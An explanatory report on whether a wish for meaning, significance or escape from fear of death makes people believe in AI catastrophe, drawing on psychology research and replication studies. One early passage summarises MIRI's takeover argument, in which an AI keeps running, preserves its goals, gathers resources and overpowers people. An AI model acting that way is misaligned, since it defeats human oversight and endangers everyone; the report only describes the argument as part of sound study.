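# Meaning, significance and heroic purpose as motives for believing in AI catastrophe

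## What does it mean to say that belief in AI catastrophe gives people purpose?

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the most cited scientists in the field consider it a serious possibility, and people have changed careers because of it. Many critics answer their arguments directly. Some also suggest that people find those arguments convincing because expecting a catastrophe gives them something important to do, at a time when it matters who does it. In this report, the "purpose motive" is the wish for meaning, importance or a heroic role, considered as a cause of the belief.

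Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, gave one of the fuller versions of the charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, in October 2024. He wanted to explain why people who know AI well still warn of extinction. Several of the incentives he lists concern money. Large companies want regulation that burdens their competitors, entrepreneurs can impress investors with a technology powerful enough to end the world, and businesses that sell help with compliance gain from new rules. Such incentives could lead someone to talk about doom without believing in it. Ng comes closer to purpose when he writes that warnings attract attention and allow a person to "play savior". He has watched people start with mild statements, receive praise, and grow more alarmist. He thinks some of them then keep going because they want to stay consistent with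 what they have already said. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is harsher. In a June 2023 essay, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he assigned the people he calls doomers to "apocalypse cults" and divided campaigners for regulation into "Bootleggers", who stand to profit, and "Baptists", who sincerely believe. The charge that people believe in AI catastrophe because it gives them purpose applies to the Baptists. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that Andreessen used the cult label again in April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Several scholars in the article interpret both doomers and their opponents in religious terms.

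People still question each other's motives in debates about AI risk. Rebecca Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, describes how some people took a researcher's alarmed resignation from the AI company Anthropic for a publicity stunt, and Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for the story of doom. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from these debates, one speaker attributes talk of extinction to male status anxiety, while six speakers on the pessimistic side complain that researchers and institutions look away because the risks are unsettling.

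People who believe in AI catastrophe sometimes say that the belief gives them purpose. In *I wanted to make the future good, not save it*, a French tech worker who writes as aelerinya describes working on cryptocurrency in the hope of a better future, with time left over to enjoy life. Aelerinya then became convinced that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do whatever a person can, might arrive soon and destroy everything. Safety work, aelerinya writes, is "possibly the most meaningful work I could have", and "I like that it matters just so much". But the essay ends with "But this was not what I wanted from life." A critic could cite the essay as evidence that the belief provides meaning, though a defender could reply that aelerinya had wanted a different life.

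### The argument for AI catastrophe

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, sets out the reasoning for expecting catastrophe. Computers already far exceed brains in speed and memory, so there is no reason to expect AI to stop improving at the human level, and systems well beyond people would probably come soon after systems that match them. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which requires a system to keep pursuing an outcome and work around obstacles. Developers train the system until its behaviour looks right rather than writing in its goals, and they have no reliable way to check what it would pursue once it became much more capable. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and gathers resources. A superhuman system with the wrong goal would therefore come into conflict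 with people over control, and would win. People could not rely on trial and error, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Other experts are far less sure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the book's conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with other goals would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Because there is no agreed estimate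 of the risk, it is hard to show that believers exaggerate it.

### Four claims under one charge

The fault that critics have in mind is usually called motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. For example, a person may look only for evidence that supports that conclusion, or may consider evidence on both sides but hold the opposing evidence to a stricter standard.

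The claim that people believe in AI catastrophe because it gives them purpose can mean at least four things, and only two of them imply that the believer is reasoning badly.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: people who want purpose are more likely to take up the subject | Those who took it up already wanted purpose more than people who heard the same arguments and moved on | The two groups wanted purpose equally beforehand |
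| Inflation: the wish for purpose raises the probability people give to catastrophe above what their evidence supports | Among people with the same information, those who want purpose more give higher numbers | The numbers stay the same when a role appears or disappears |
| Persistence: the wish for purpose keeps people believing after the evidence has turned against them | After a failed forecast, the people with most purpose at stake revise least | They revise as far and as fast as detached observers |
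| Side effect: the belief came from other causes, and purpose followed from it | Purpose arrives after the belief, and the belief survives if the purpose fades | The search for purpose came first, and the belief rises and falls with it |

Selection is the mildest of these. Someone may join the fire brigade out of a craving for excitement, but the fires are still real. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk, suggests how strong selection can be. Before the talk, the median listener put the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded at 50%, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given a median of 5%, though to a differently worded question. The audience was therefore unusual, but these figures don't show whether purpose, fear or curiosity brought them. After the talk the median was 70%, and the people who had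 known least about the subject moved furthest. A sceptic may see inflation in that rise, but a good argument would also have moved listeners, especially those new to it.

Selection may also work in the opposite direction. Ng complained in an earlier Halloween letter, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, that worry about extinction was scaring young people away from AI. If he is right, a study of only the people who stayed in AI would miss those the belief drove away.

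Inflation is harder to establish because the correlations that seem relevant tend to fit every explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those more familiar with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal) tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. It may be that worried people choose to study safety, that people who study safety come to need the danger to be large, or that they learn facts that justify more concern. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would also have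 to measure people's wish for purpose, preferably before they began studying safety.

We can test whether people keep believing after the evidence turns against them only if it has turned, and if someone said in advance what would count as turning. Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed AI risk, tried to do this in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published 31 months before the date it proposes. Valentine suggests that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did at the time of writing, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. One reply objected that most people with fairly short forecasts think the most likely period is around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would refute very little. Valentine also points out that a famous forecast may change what people do, and its failure to come true can then look like a sign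 that the warning worked. The proposal is still a better test than most, because it fixes a date before anyone knows the result. It would be better still if each believer wrote down their own forecast, and a researcher compared how people whose work depends on the danger revised their forecasts with how people who have no stake in it revised theirs.

The claim that purpose is a side effect of the belief depends on which came first. aelerinya already had a satisfying cause, became convinced of the danger, and only then found the new work meaningful. Soareverix, a commenter on LessWrong, read an essay by Yudkowsky at 21 and at 24 does AI safety research, in a life "not glorious" but "still deeply rewarding". Both accounts are consistent with the belief coming first, but they are memories told by people who still hold it, and someone who had come for the purpose might well remember coming for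 the arguments. Even if purpose did not inflate the belief at first, it can later help sustain it, because people whose work and friendships depend on the danger have something to lose by changing their minds.

Owen, an invented example, tests payroll software. In 2024 he reads about AI risk. A year later he leaves his job to work for a safety organisation, tells his friends that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and says he has never felt so useful. At the end of 2026 he still gives the same estimate.

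Perhaps Owen was bored and wanted a cause, and would be working on malaria if someone had lent him a different book. This is selection alone if any careful reader would take the same 40% from the material he read. Or perhaps a careful reader would have come away with 10%, and Owen inflated his number by skimming the rebuttals because 10% did not seem enough to rebuild a life around. It is persistence if he reached 40% fairly, later saw results that should have brought him down to 15%, and explained them away because he could not face going back to payroll. Or he may have found the arguments horrible, left a job he liked out of duty, and been surprised to find that he enjoyed being needed.

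In every version, Owen's friends see the same career and hear the same estimate and the same remark about feeling useful. Asking him might not help, since he may not know. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a paper about software agents that borrows its definition of motivated reasoning from human psychology, makes the general point that biased and unbiased reasoners can reach identical conclusions, so an investigator has to examine the steps that led to them. For Owen, that would mean looking at letters from before 2024, a list of what he read and what he left unread, and a record of how his estimate changed when the news was good.

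### Wanting a dreadful thing to be true

The purpose motive is an odd case of wishful thinking, because wishful thinking usually leads to comforting beliefs. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge messages that AI may have written, cites earlier work showing that people often keep over-optimistic beliefs because they feel good, and will even give up some accuracy to do so. Belief in AI catastrophe does not feel good in that way. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a forum writer describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone and everything one values within a decade or two. Another, in *the particular loneliness of believing this is the most*, recalls watching friends' interest turn to disbelief and then to fear for the writer's state of mind, and later feeling guilty for softening the message.

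Purpose makes sense as a motive for this belief only if the reward is something other than the catastrophe itself. A person who doesn't want a catastrophe may still want the role of helping to prevent one, and that role exists only if the danger is real.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody tries to prevent it, and let *r* be the share of that risk that effort could remove. Effort can then reduce the risk by *p* × *r*. If *p* is 90% and *r* is one half, effort can reduce the risk by 45 percentage points, and it is hard to imagine more important work. If *p* is 1%, the same *r* gives a reduction of half a percentage point, which is still a great deal for a whole species but less stirring. If *p* is 90% and *r* is zero, nothing people do can reduce the risk. A wish for purpose should therefore push people towards thinking catastrophe is likely but avoidable, and it gives them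 no reason to think catastrophe is certain.

MIRI's estimate describes a danger that is both likely and avoidable, since its 90% applies only if governments fail to act. But every practical warning does the same. An engineer who reports that a dam will burst unless someone lowers the water may have no interest in heroism. The form of the belief is therefore weak evidence of where it came from. Whether the belief changes as hope of prevention shrinks would be stronger evidence. If someone concludes that prevention is nearly impossible and still gives catastrophe the same high probability, the belief has lasted longer than their hope of helping to prevent it, so the purpose motive cannot be what sustains the belief.

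This kind of fatalism does exist. Valentine reports hearing around LessWrong that "all that's left is to die with dignity". But Valentine attributes the doom talk to a different motive, old and unrecognised pain that people express by talking about the end of the world. On that account hopelessness is no obstacle, because a more desperate picture expresses the pain more forcefully. We would therefore expect a community in search of purpose to resist the conclusion that nothing can help, while one in search of comfort for its pain might drift towards it.

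People who have no hope of preventing an AI catastrophe may still find other consolations. aelerinya lists "that I'll get to see the end times" among the things to like about the situation. People can enjoy that just as much if they aren't trying to prevent the catastrophe, and even if it can't be prevented.

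## How does the need to matter draw people to a cause?

A person who wants an important role has to find a cause that offers one. Arie Kruglanski, a social psychologist at the University of Maryland, has tried to explain how this happens, mostly by studying people who join or support violent movements. His significance-quest theory also covers soldiers, activists and ambitious executives, so applying it to people who worry about AI doesn't imply that they are violent.

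Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, assume that everyone needs social worth, which means mattering to people whose opinion they value and having their respect. This differs from self-esteem, since a suffragette could think well of herself while most of society looked down on her. Kruglanski and colleagues think a lack of social worth drives social movements more than a lack of self-esteem does.

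### Need, narrative and network

People differ in how much significance they want, and even very ambitious people spend some of their time on other things, so something has to activate the need. Humiliation, rejection or failure can do it, because the person has lost significance and wants it back. The threat of a loss can also do it, as when someone will lose face unless they volunteer for a dangerous mission. The third trigger is a chance to gain significance, for example by doing something heroic. Kruglanski and colleagues note that research on extremism has dealt almost exclusively with grievance and humiliation, but they also describe an experiment on gain. After writing about how a personal hero inspired them, participants had a stronger wish than a control group to be respected and to mean more to other people.

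Unlike hungry people, who know that they should eat, people who want to matter have to learn from others what would make them matter. In this theory, they learn this from a narrative, a shared account of which actions and qualities deserve respect. One community may respect courage in battle, another academic success or kindness to strangers.

The network is the group of people whose respect the person wants. Its members confirm that the narrative is true, and they give status to those who live by it. Violent groups reward violence with status and veneration, according to *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, a test of the theory. Networks also protect their narratives by rejecting members who stray from the consensus. Researchers often call the theory the 3N model because its three elements are need, narrative and network.

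Many acts can satisfy the same need, so someone who fails to win respect in one way may try another. This matters for anyone hoping to draw people out of a destructive cause.

Most of the time a person's needs restrain each other. Someone may want glory but also want to stay alive and see their children. Kruglanski attributes extreme behaviour, such as giving up a great deal for a cause, to motivational imbalance, in which one need becomes so strong that the others no longer restrain it. Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, illustrate this with a person who needs money so badly that they take a dangerous job, neglect their friends or rob a bank. *Means substitutability in personal significance restoration* applies the same idea to stalking between romantic partners and to workaholism, which according to the paper affects more than 10% of Americans. A person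 can be extreme in this sense without being violent or wrong about anything.

### Evidence from experiments and surveys

Several experiments support the claim that a loss of significance pushes people towards the values of their group. Kruglanski and colleagues describe one in which American students recalled a time when someone had humiliated them. Democrats then endorsed extreme Democratic values more strongly than a control group did, and Republicans did the same with extreme Republican values. In another, Dutch adults who had been frustrated in a task were most willing to volunteer to help refugees if their family and friends valued volunteering. In a third, Americans read about a supposed norm among college-educated people, either for or against military intervention in Syria. Frustration made participants more likely to agree with the norm they had read about.

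So the same setback can make people more warlike or more charitable, depending on what they think their group admires. Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019), in *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*, looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed 335 Tamils in Sri Lanka, 260 Muslims in Morocco, and two samples of Muslims in Indonesia (379 and 324 people). In each survey, they compared people in a more radical setting with people in a less radical one. In Sri Lanka, these were former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that used suicide bombings, and Tamils from the same communities who had never joined. In Morocco, they were residents of Tetouan, a city known for terrorist recruitment, and residents of Casablanca.

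They distinguished between a collective and an individual quest. The collective quest is the feeling that one's group does not get the recognition it deserves. They measured the individual quest by asking how much people felt worthless, ashamed or unimportant. The table shows the change in support for violence associated with a one-point increase on each measure, in points on the questionnaire's scale. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to rule out zero.

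| Survey | Groups compared (less radical, more radical) | Collective quest (less, more) | Individual quest (less, more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Other Tamils, former Tamil Tigers | −0.21, 0.13* | 0.29, 0.10* |
| Morocco | Casablanca, Tetouan | 0.42, 1.06 | 0.20*, −0.17 |
| Indonesia, first survey | Moderates, jihadists | 0.40, 0.82 | 0.22*, −0.20* |
| Indonesia, second survey | Moderates, jihadists | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.63 |

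In three of the four surveys, the collective quest had a stronger positive link with support for violence in the more radical setting, as the theory predicts. The exception was the second Indonesian survey, where the setting instead changed the effect of the individual quest. Jasko and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that these jihadists no longer separated their own standing from that of Muslims in general.

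Jasko and colleagues also measured commitment to the movement's goals, such as a separate Tamil state or rule by Islamic clerics, which is closer to belief than support for violence is. The collective quest predicted this commitment in all ten groups they examined (the Indonesian surveys also included a middle group of non-violent Islamists). The individual quest predicted it only among the jihadists of the second Indonesian survey. This is evidence against the simplest version of the purpose motive, in which someone who feels worthless adopts a dramatic cause to feel better. A version based on ambition is still plausible, because a person can want to do great things without feeling worthless. The strong results for the collective quest need some caution, because one item used to measure it was "I will never be satisfied until Tamils get the recognition they deserve", and people who agree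 with that are likely to want a Tamil state too.

These studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether people who feel that their group has been slighted join radical organisations, or whether the organisations teach them to feel slighted. The first explanation is somewhat less likely in the Moroccan comparison, because most people don't choose their city for its politics.

### Feeling insignificant and wanting significance

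Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *Significance Quest*, combined 42 studies of the theory from 17 reports. They found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the "quest for significance", moderately with narrative and network, and only weakly with the "need for significance". These results seem contradictory, since the quest is supposed to come from the need.

The terms "need" and "quest" probably refer to different stages. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a systematic review of 84 studies, treats the need as the trigger, chiefly a loss of significance, and the quest as the motivation it sets off. The review found inconsistent evidence linking loss to extremism, but more consistent evidence for the quest. Many people who are humiliated withdraw, get over it, or find respect at home, whereas someone who reports a strong desire to matter has already responded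 in a particular way.

Wood and Hales found the same split in a larger meta-analysis, which covered 30,082 people and included the needs for belonging, self-esteem and self-actualisation as well as respect. The pooled correlation between needs and extremism was 0.02, practically zero. When they separated satisfaction from desire, people whose needs were better satisfied were slightly less extreme (r = −0.09), while people who wanted these things more were more extreme (r = 0.21). A correlation of 0.21 is ordinary for social psychology, but it means differences in desire account for only about 4% of the variation in extremism.

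Part of the gap may still come from the questionnaires. Da Silva and colleagues found that the choice of measure or manipulation affected the size of the associations, and researchers don't agree on what to measure. Waterschoot, Waterschoot and Roets (2025), for instance, treat significance as a matter of autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Jasko and colleagues' "quest" scale mostly measures feelings of insignificance, which would probably count as loss in the systematic review's terms.

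Almost all of this research concerns what people say they believe, support or would do. Only two of the 248 correlations in Wood and Hales's analysis involved actual behaviour. The overall correlation was −0.02 for extremism about animals and the environment, perhaps the nearest thing in their data to a cause built around a global threat. They didn't separate desire from satisfaction for this category, so opposite effects may have cancelled out.

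More recent work raises the question of how much the quest for significance adds once other causes are taken into account. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) took the twelve strongest correlates of willingness to use violence for a cause from an earlier meta-analysis and tested them against each other in 10,407 people from 40 countries. The quest for significance wasn't among the twelve. Three held up consistently: justifying violence to oneself, believing that one's group suffers discrimination, and "obsessive passion", a rigid commitment in which the cause controls the person. Obsessive passion looks a lot like motivational imbalance. A frustrated wish to matter might cause it, but the study didn't test what causes what. Hameiri, Moore-Berg and Bruneau argue in a conference abstract that the quest produces political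 violence only in people who also see themselves as victims.

### Peaceful causes and conspiracy theories

The need to matter can also lead people to peaceful but demanding actions, which makes it relevant to someone who retrains as a safety researcher. Molinario, Elster and colleagues (2025), in *Quest for Significance as a Path to Peaceful Effortful Actions*, studied such behaviour in one survey of 332 people and two experiments with 267 and 271. People seeking significance were more likely to choose demanding peaceful actions over easy ones, especially when the actions matched what they thought society valued. Presumably they did so because an easy action proves less about the person who takes it.

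Kruglanski and colleagues report something similar among Polish environmentalists trying to stop the logging of a forest. Those who camped there or chained themselves to machines felt more pride and meaning than those who attended demonstrations or gave money. Frisari (2025) concludes in *Motivated by Significance*, a doctoral thesis on attitudes to migrants, that the same quest for significance can lead people to exclude them or support them, depending on the narrative and the setting.

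The need to matter can lead to solidarity or exclusion. This flexibility helps anyone who wants to redirect a dangerous movement, but it limits what the theory can explain. We learn very little about whether someone's cause is sensible by finding that they have the need.

Belief in conspiracy theories is a more direct comparison with belief in AI catastrophe, because a conspiracy theory is also a claim about what is true. Neuroscience News' *How the Quest for Significance Fuels Conspiracy Beliefs* reports experts' view that people who feel insignificant are drawn to conspiracy theories because they make a person feel special and "in the know", and offer someone to blame. *The 3N Model and collective support for extreme measures to combat COVID-19* suggests that some people whose sense of significance had suffered in the pandemic got conspiracy theories from their networks. These interpretations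 are plausible, but they don't measure how far a wish to matter changes what people believe. Someone might also join a conspiracy-minded group for company and pick up its beliefs later.

### Applying the theory to AI catastrophe

Of the three triggers, a chance of gain seems to best fit people who take up AI safety. They learn that the next few years may decide the future of humanity and that few people are working on the problem, which could appeal even to someone who had suffered no humiliation. This weakens one defence against the charge that the need to matter drives their belief. aelerinya, the tech worker who already had a satisfying cause before becoming convinced of the danger, had no obvious loss to make up for, but an opportunity can activate the need in a contented person too.

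Losing significance may draw some people to a cause. Suppose a programmer prided herself on her skill until an AI system began doing her job better. According to the theory, she might look for a cause that restores her lost significance. But she has also learned something about how capable AI is. If she then gives a higher probability to catastrophe, a researcher whose survey recorded only her hurt pride and her estimate could easily mistake a response to evidence for motivated reasoning.

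The narrative is distinct from the argument for AI catastrophe, though the two are easy to confuse. MIRI's reasoning about goals, training and control is a set of claims about technology. A narrative in Kruglanski's sense adds that people who work to prevent the catastrophe deserve special respect, and someone could accept all of MIRI's claims without believing this. World-saving ideals of this kind exist among the rationalists, a community that grew up around LessWrong. Kruglanski's theory gives a reason to expect these ideals to attract people who want to matter, but the truth of the technical claims doesn't depend on the ideals.

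The network's effect depends largely on what its members admire. Andrew Ng described people who received praise for mild warnings and grew more alarmist. In a group like that, a wish for respect would push risk estimates up. But if a group admires accurate forecasting and public changes of mind, members who want respect would have a reason to lower their estimates when the news is good. The Syria experiment suggests that people who feel frustrated move towards whatever norm they think their group holds. To predict the direction of any bias among people worried about AI, we would need to know whether they gain more respect for being alarmed or for being accurate, and the answer may differ between a research group and a protest movement.

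In an exploratory analysis, Jasko and colleagues found that Indonesian jihadists felt more distant than moderates did from their friends, family and country, and that those who felt most distant supported violence more. A person whose friends all share one belief would lose more by giving it up than a person with several circles of friends. If that holds for people worried about AI, it would mainly affect how long they keep the belief, and they could reduce the risk by keeping old friendships.

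Motivational imbalance is harder to use as evidence, because believing that danger is near can also make people neglect their other needs. A safety researcher who stops saving for retirement and neglects her friends may have let the need to matter crowd out everything else, or she may think the world is likely to end in ten years and be acting on that belief.

Kruglanski and his colleagues built the theory to explain commitment and action. It is most useful for the selection claim, that people who want purpose are more likely to take up the subject, though even there the field evidence is mostly correlational. It also offers some support for the side-effect claim. Kruglanski and colleagues summarise six studies of labour, feminist and environmental activists, in which people who thought a cause more important were more willing to act for it peacefully, partly because they gained more significance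 from taking part. The model in those studies starts with the importance of the cause and treats significance as something activists gain by acting.

The theory is much less informative about inflation, the claim that a wish for purpose raises the probability people give to catastrophe. None of this research is about AI, and supporting a separate state or volunteering to help refugees is different from estimating a probability. In the closest result, white people in New Zealand and the United States who felt disempowered were less certain that the gunmen in two mass shootings by white supremacists had acted out of hatred or prejudice. That is a judgement about a fact, and it seems to have shifted in a direction that protected the group's standing. But the result is a correlation, and excusing one's own side is quite different from believing in a danger that gives one a role.

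A researcher could test more directly whether the wish for significance inflates estimates of the risk by giving two groups the same technical briefing about AI and telling only one of them that people with their skills could help. If it does, the group told they could help should give higher estimates, and the difference should be largest among people who had said beforehand that they wanted to matter more. The researcher would have to ask both groups how likely catastrophe is if nobody acts, since telling people that they can help might reasonably make them more hopeful about the outcome.

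Research on self-affirmation suggests a way to test whether the need to matter helps belief in AI catastrophe persist. Kruglanski and colleagues cite many experiments in which people who first affirmed a value important to them became less defensive about information that challenged their views. In a similar experiment, some AI safety researchers could write about their families or their music, and others about something neutral, before they all read strong evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought. If the first group lowered their estimates of the danger more, that would suggest that the need to matter had made the second group less willing to revise theirs.

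## Do fear of death and loss of control make catastrophe easier to believe in?

While Kruglanski's theory starts from people's desire to matter, two other theories start from what people want to escape: the knowledge that they will die and the feeling that they have no control over what happens to them. Both theories draw on the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought people manage their fear of death by taking on the heroic roles their culture offers. Becker also suggested in 1969 that people may find a powerful enemy reassuring because they can at least name it and fight it.

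A critic could use either idea against people who expect an AI catastrophe. The critic might say that fighting it makes them feel that some part of them will outlast their deaths, or that they find a hostile machine easier to live with than a future nobody controls. In either case, a need for relief from fear would be raising their estimates of the risk, which is close to the inflation claim. The two claims differ because someone can want relief from fear without wanting a purpose, but a heroic role could supply both.

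### Terror management theory

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. They argued that people badly want to live but know they will die, and that this knowledge would cause crippling anxiety without a defence against it. One defence is a cultural worldview, a shared account of what the world is like and what makes a life valuable. The other is self-esteem, which in this theory means the feeling of living up to that account.

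In *Awareness and Athanasia*, a master's thesis on the theory, Scott (2019) explains that these defences might work because they offer a kind of immortality. It may be literal, as in a belief in heaven, or symbolic, as when people expect their work, reputation or nation to carry something of them forward. Someone who helped save the human race would have an exceptionally good claim to symbolic immortality.

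To test the theory, researchers remind people of death, which is called mortality salience, and see whether they then defend their worldview more strongly. In the standard experiment, participants describe how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them as they die and after they are dead. A control group answers the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but unlikely to remind them of death. Everyone then spends a few minutes on a dull task, such as a personality questionnaire, because earlier studies had found that the effect took time to appear. The researchers then measure how participants judge someone who upholds or violates their culture's values. In an early study that Scott describes, judges who had thought about their own deaths set a penalty for a prostitute more than nine times as high as other judges did.

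### Death reminders and the end of the world

In *Death and end times*, Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance (2018) applied this method to religious beliefs about the apocalypse. A reminder of death strengthened those beliefs in people who scored higher on religious fundamentalism and weakened them in people who scored lower. Terror management theory can explain both results. For a fundamentalist, the prophecy is part of a worldview that also promises eternal life. For most other people, it is part of a worldview they don't share, and they may reject it more firmly when they feel threatened.

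So thinking about death seems to make the end of the world more believable only to people who already rely on a worldview that includes it. Owen, the invented software tester, had no such worldview when he first read about AI risk in 2024, and the theory gives no reason to think fear of death would have drawn him to the subject. By the end of 2026, his job depends on the danger and he values himself for fighting it, so a reminder of death might make him defend his estimate more stubbornly. If the theory is right, fear of death supports the persistence claim more than it explains why people believed at first.

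It would be hard to see this happening in real life, because people who work on preventing extinction already think about death a good deal as a result of what they believe.

In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) came closer to the case of AI by asking people to evaluate an article that predicted the end of humanity on scientific grounds. They found that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who didn't. According to a news article on the research (Levesque, 2016), believers and non-believers in the second of the five studies, which had 81 participants, accepted an unrelated scientific article about equally, so the believers weren't simply more trusting of science.

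The next three studies, with 80, 144 and 74 participants, examined symbolic immortality. Soul believers became more resistant to the prediction of humanity's end after answering questions that made them think about leaving a mark on the world. The pattern remained in the last study, which moved the end to between 50 and 200 years away so that participants wouldn't think of the deaths of their own friends and families. The samples are small once divided by belief and questionnaire, and agreeing with an article isn't the same as estimating a probability. But the results make sense, because even people who expect their souls to survive the end of humanity would lose their reputations.

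Belief in AI catastrophe is hard to explain as a defence against death. People who don't expect an afterlife have to rely on symbolic immortality, and extinction would destroy it completely, leaving no descendants, readers or country to remember them. If they fear death, the theory predicts that they will want to believe humanity has a long future.

Scott tested a version of this prediction by asking people how long their country would last, on a scale from zero to 10,000 years. In the first study, of 102 Canadian students, the main analysis found no reliable effect of thinking about death. An effect appeared only among the third of students who felt most strongly Canadian. In that group, those who had written about death gave Canada an average of 6,520 years, compared with 3,187 for those who had written about dental pain. The second study, of 272 Americans, also found no overall effect.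 Americans who identified strongly with their country and had little belief in an afterlife gave it almost 2,000 more years after a death reminder, but Scott measured afterlife belief at the end of the survey, when the reminder had already changed some people's answers about it. This evidence is weak, and Scott treats much of it as preliminary, but it suggests that fear of death makes secular people more optimistic about the survival of groups they belong to.

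A critic could still argue that fear of death draws people to the belief by offering them a heroic role. Extinction offers no symbolic immortality, but preventing it might, since people could honour the rescuers for as long as humanity lasted. As with the purpose motive, this only works if the danger is both likely and avoidable. To enjoy the role, a person also has to accept that everyone they love may soon die, and the forum writer who described the "utterly crushing weight" of that expectation seems to have found little relief. On this theory, people should embrace the belief if the role comforts them more than the danger terrifies them, and otherwise avoid it, but the theory gives us no way to weigh the two. Because it is compatible with either outcome, we can't use someone's belief in AI catastrophe as evidence that fear of death caused it.

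### Attempts to repeat the mortality-salience effect

The discussion so far has assumed that the laboratory effect is real. Researchers have published hundreds of studies that seem to confirm it, but the large attempts to repeat it have mostly failed.

In the best known of these replications, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment with 2,220 people. In the original, Americans who imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than Americans who imagined watching television. Some laboratories followed a protocol approved by experts in the theory, while others designed their own. The effect didn't appear with either type of protocol. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original finding was a false positive, or that the conditions it needs are unknown or no longer exist.

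In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues report a final estimated difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. This difference is very small and consistent with zero.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (a co-founder of the theory) objected that the project hadn't followed its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect in the original direction.

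Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data under both sets of rules, and under a third set that kept as many people as possible. The table shows the Bayes factors they calculated, with the number of participants in brackets. A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if death reminders do nothing as they are if the reminders have the same positive effect in every laboratory. Figures below 1 are evidence for that effect.

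| People included | Original team's rules | Critics' rules | Widest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.35 (1,544) | 2.16 (699) | 10.33 (2,211) |
| White and born in the US | 4.21 (1,223) | 0.95 (378) | 13.99 (983) |
| Also strongly identified with America | 4.50 (1,070) | 0.79 (225) | 2.77 (272) |

The table includes the lower two rows because the experts had said the effect might occur only in those groups. The original team applied these limits only in laboratories that used the experts' protocol, which is why its numbers fall so little. Under the critics' rules, the figures are all close to 1, which means too few people remain to settle the question. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried 45 combinations of rules. Only two favoured an effect, the stronger by a factor of just 1.7.

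The strictest test of the theory remains undecided. But if an effect appears only among white, American-born people with a strong attachment to America, and only under an approved protocol, it's a poor basis for explaining what a mixed group of programmers believes about AI.

Other attempts have failed too. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no increase in patriotism among 101 Norwegians in a laboratory or 784 Americans online.

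Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether the writing task makes people think about death in the first place. They collected data from 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. In one version, participants filled in the gaps in 25 words, six of which could become words about death. COFF _ _, for example, can be "coffin" or "coffee". People who had written about their own death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average than people who had written about dental pain. So the task works, but Rife and colleagues doubt that such a small increase would change anyone's values.

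They also found that people who waited before doing the word task produced fewer death-related words than people who did it straight away. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on these findings, points out that terror management researchers often find effects only after a delay. These researchers explained the delay by assuming that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return more strongly. The new results contradict that assumption, which is a problem for the theory.

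Hundreds of terror management studies have reported positive results, but journals tend to publish successes, so a large literature can build up around a small effect or none. Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked at how the significant results were distributed in *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*. If an effect is real, very strong results should be more common than results that only just pass the threshold for significance. They concluded that the effect was real but much smaller than researchers had believed. A larger analysis by the same group, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, covered 860 published studies and also found effects above zero.

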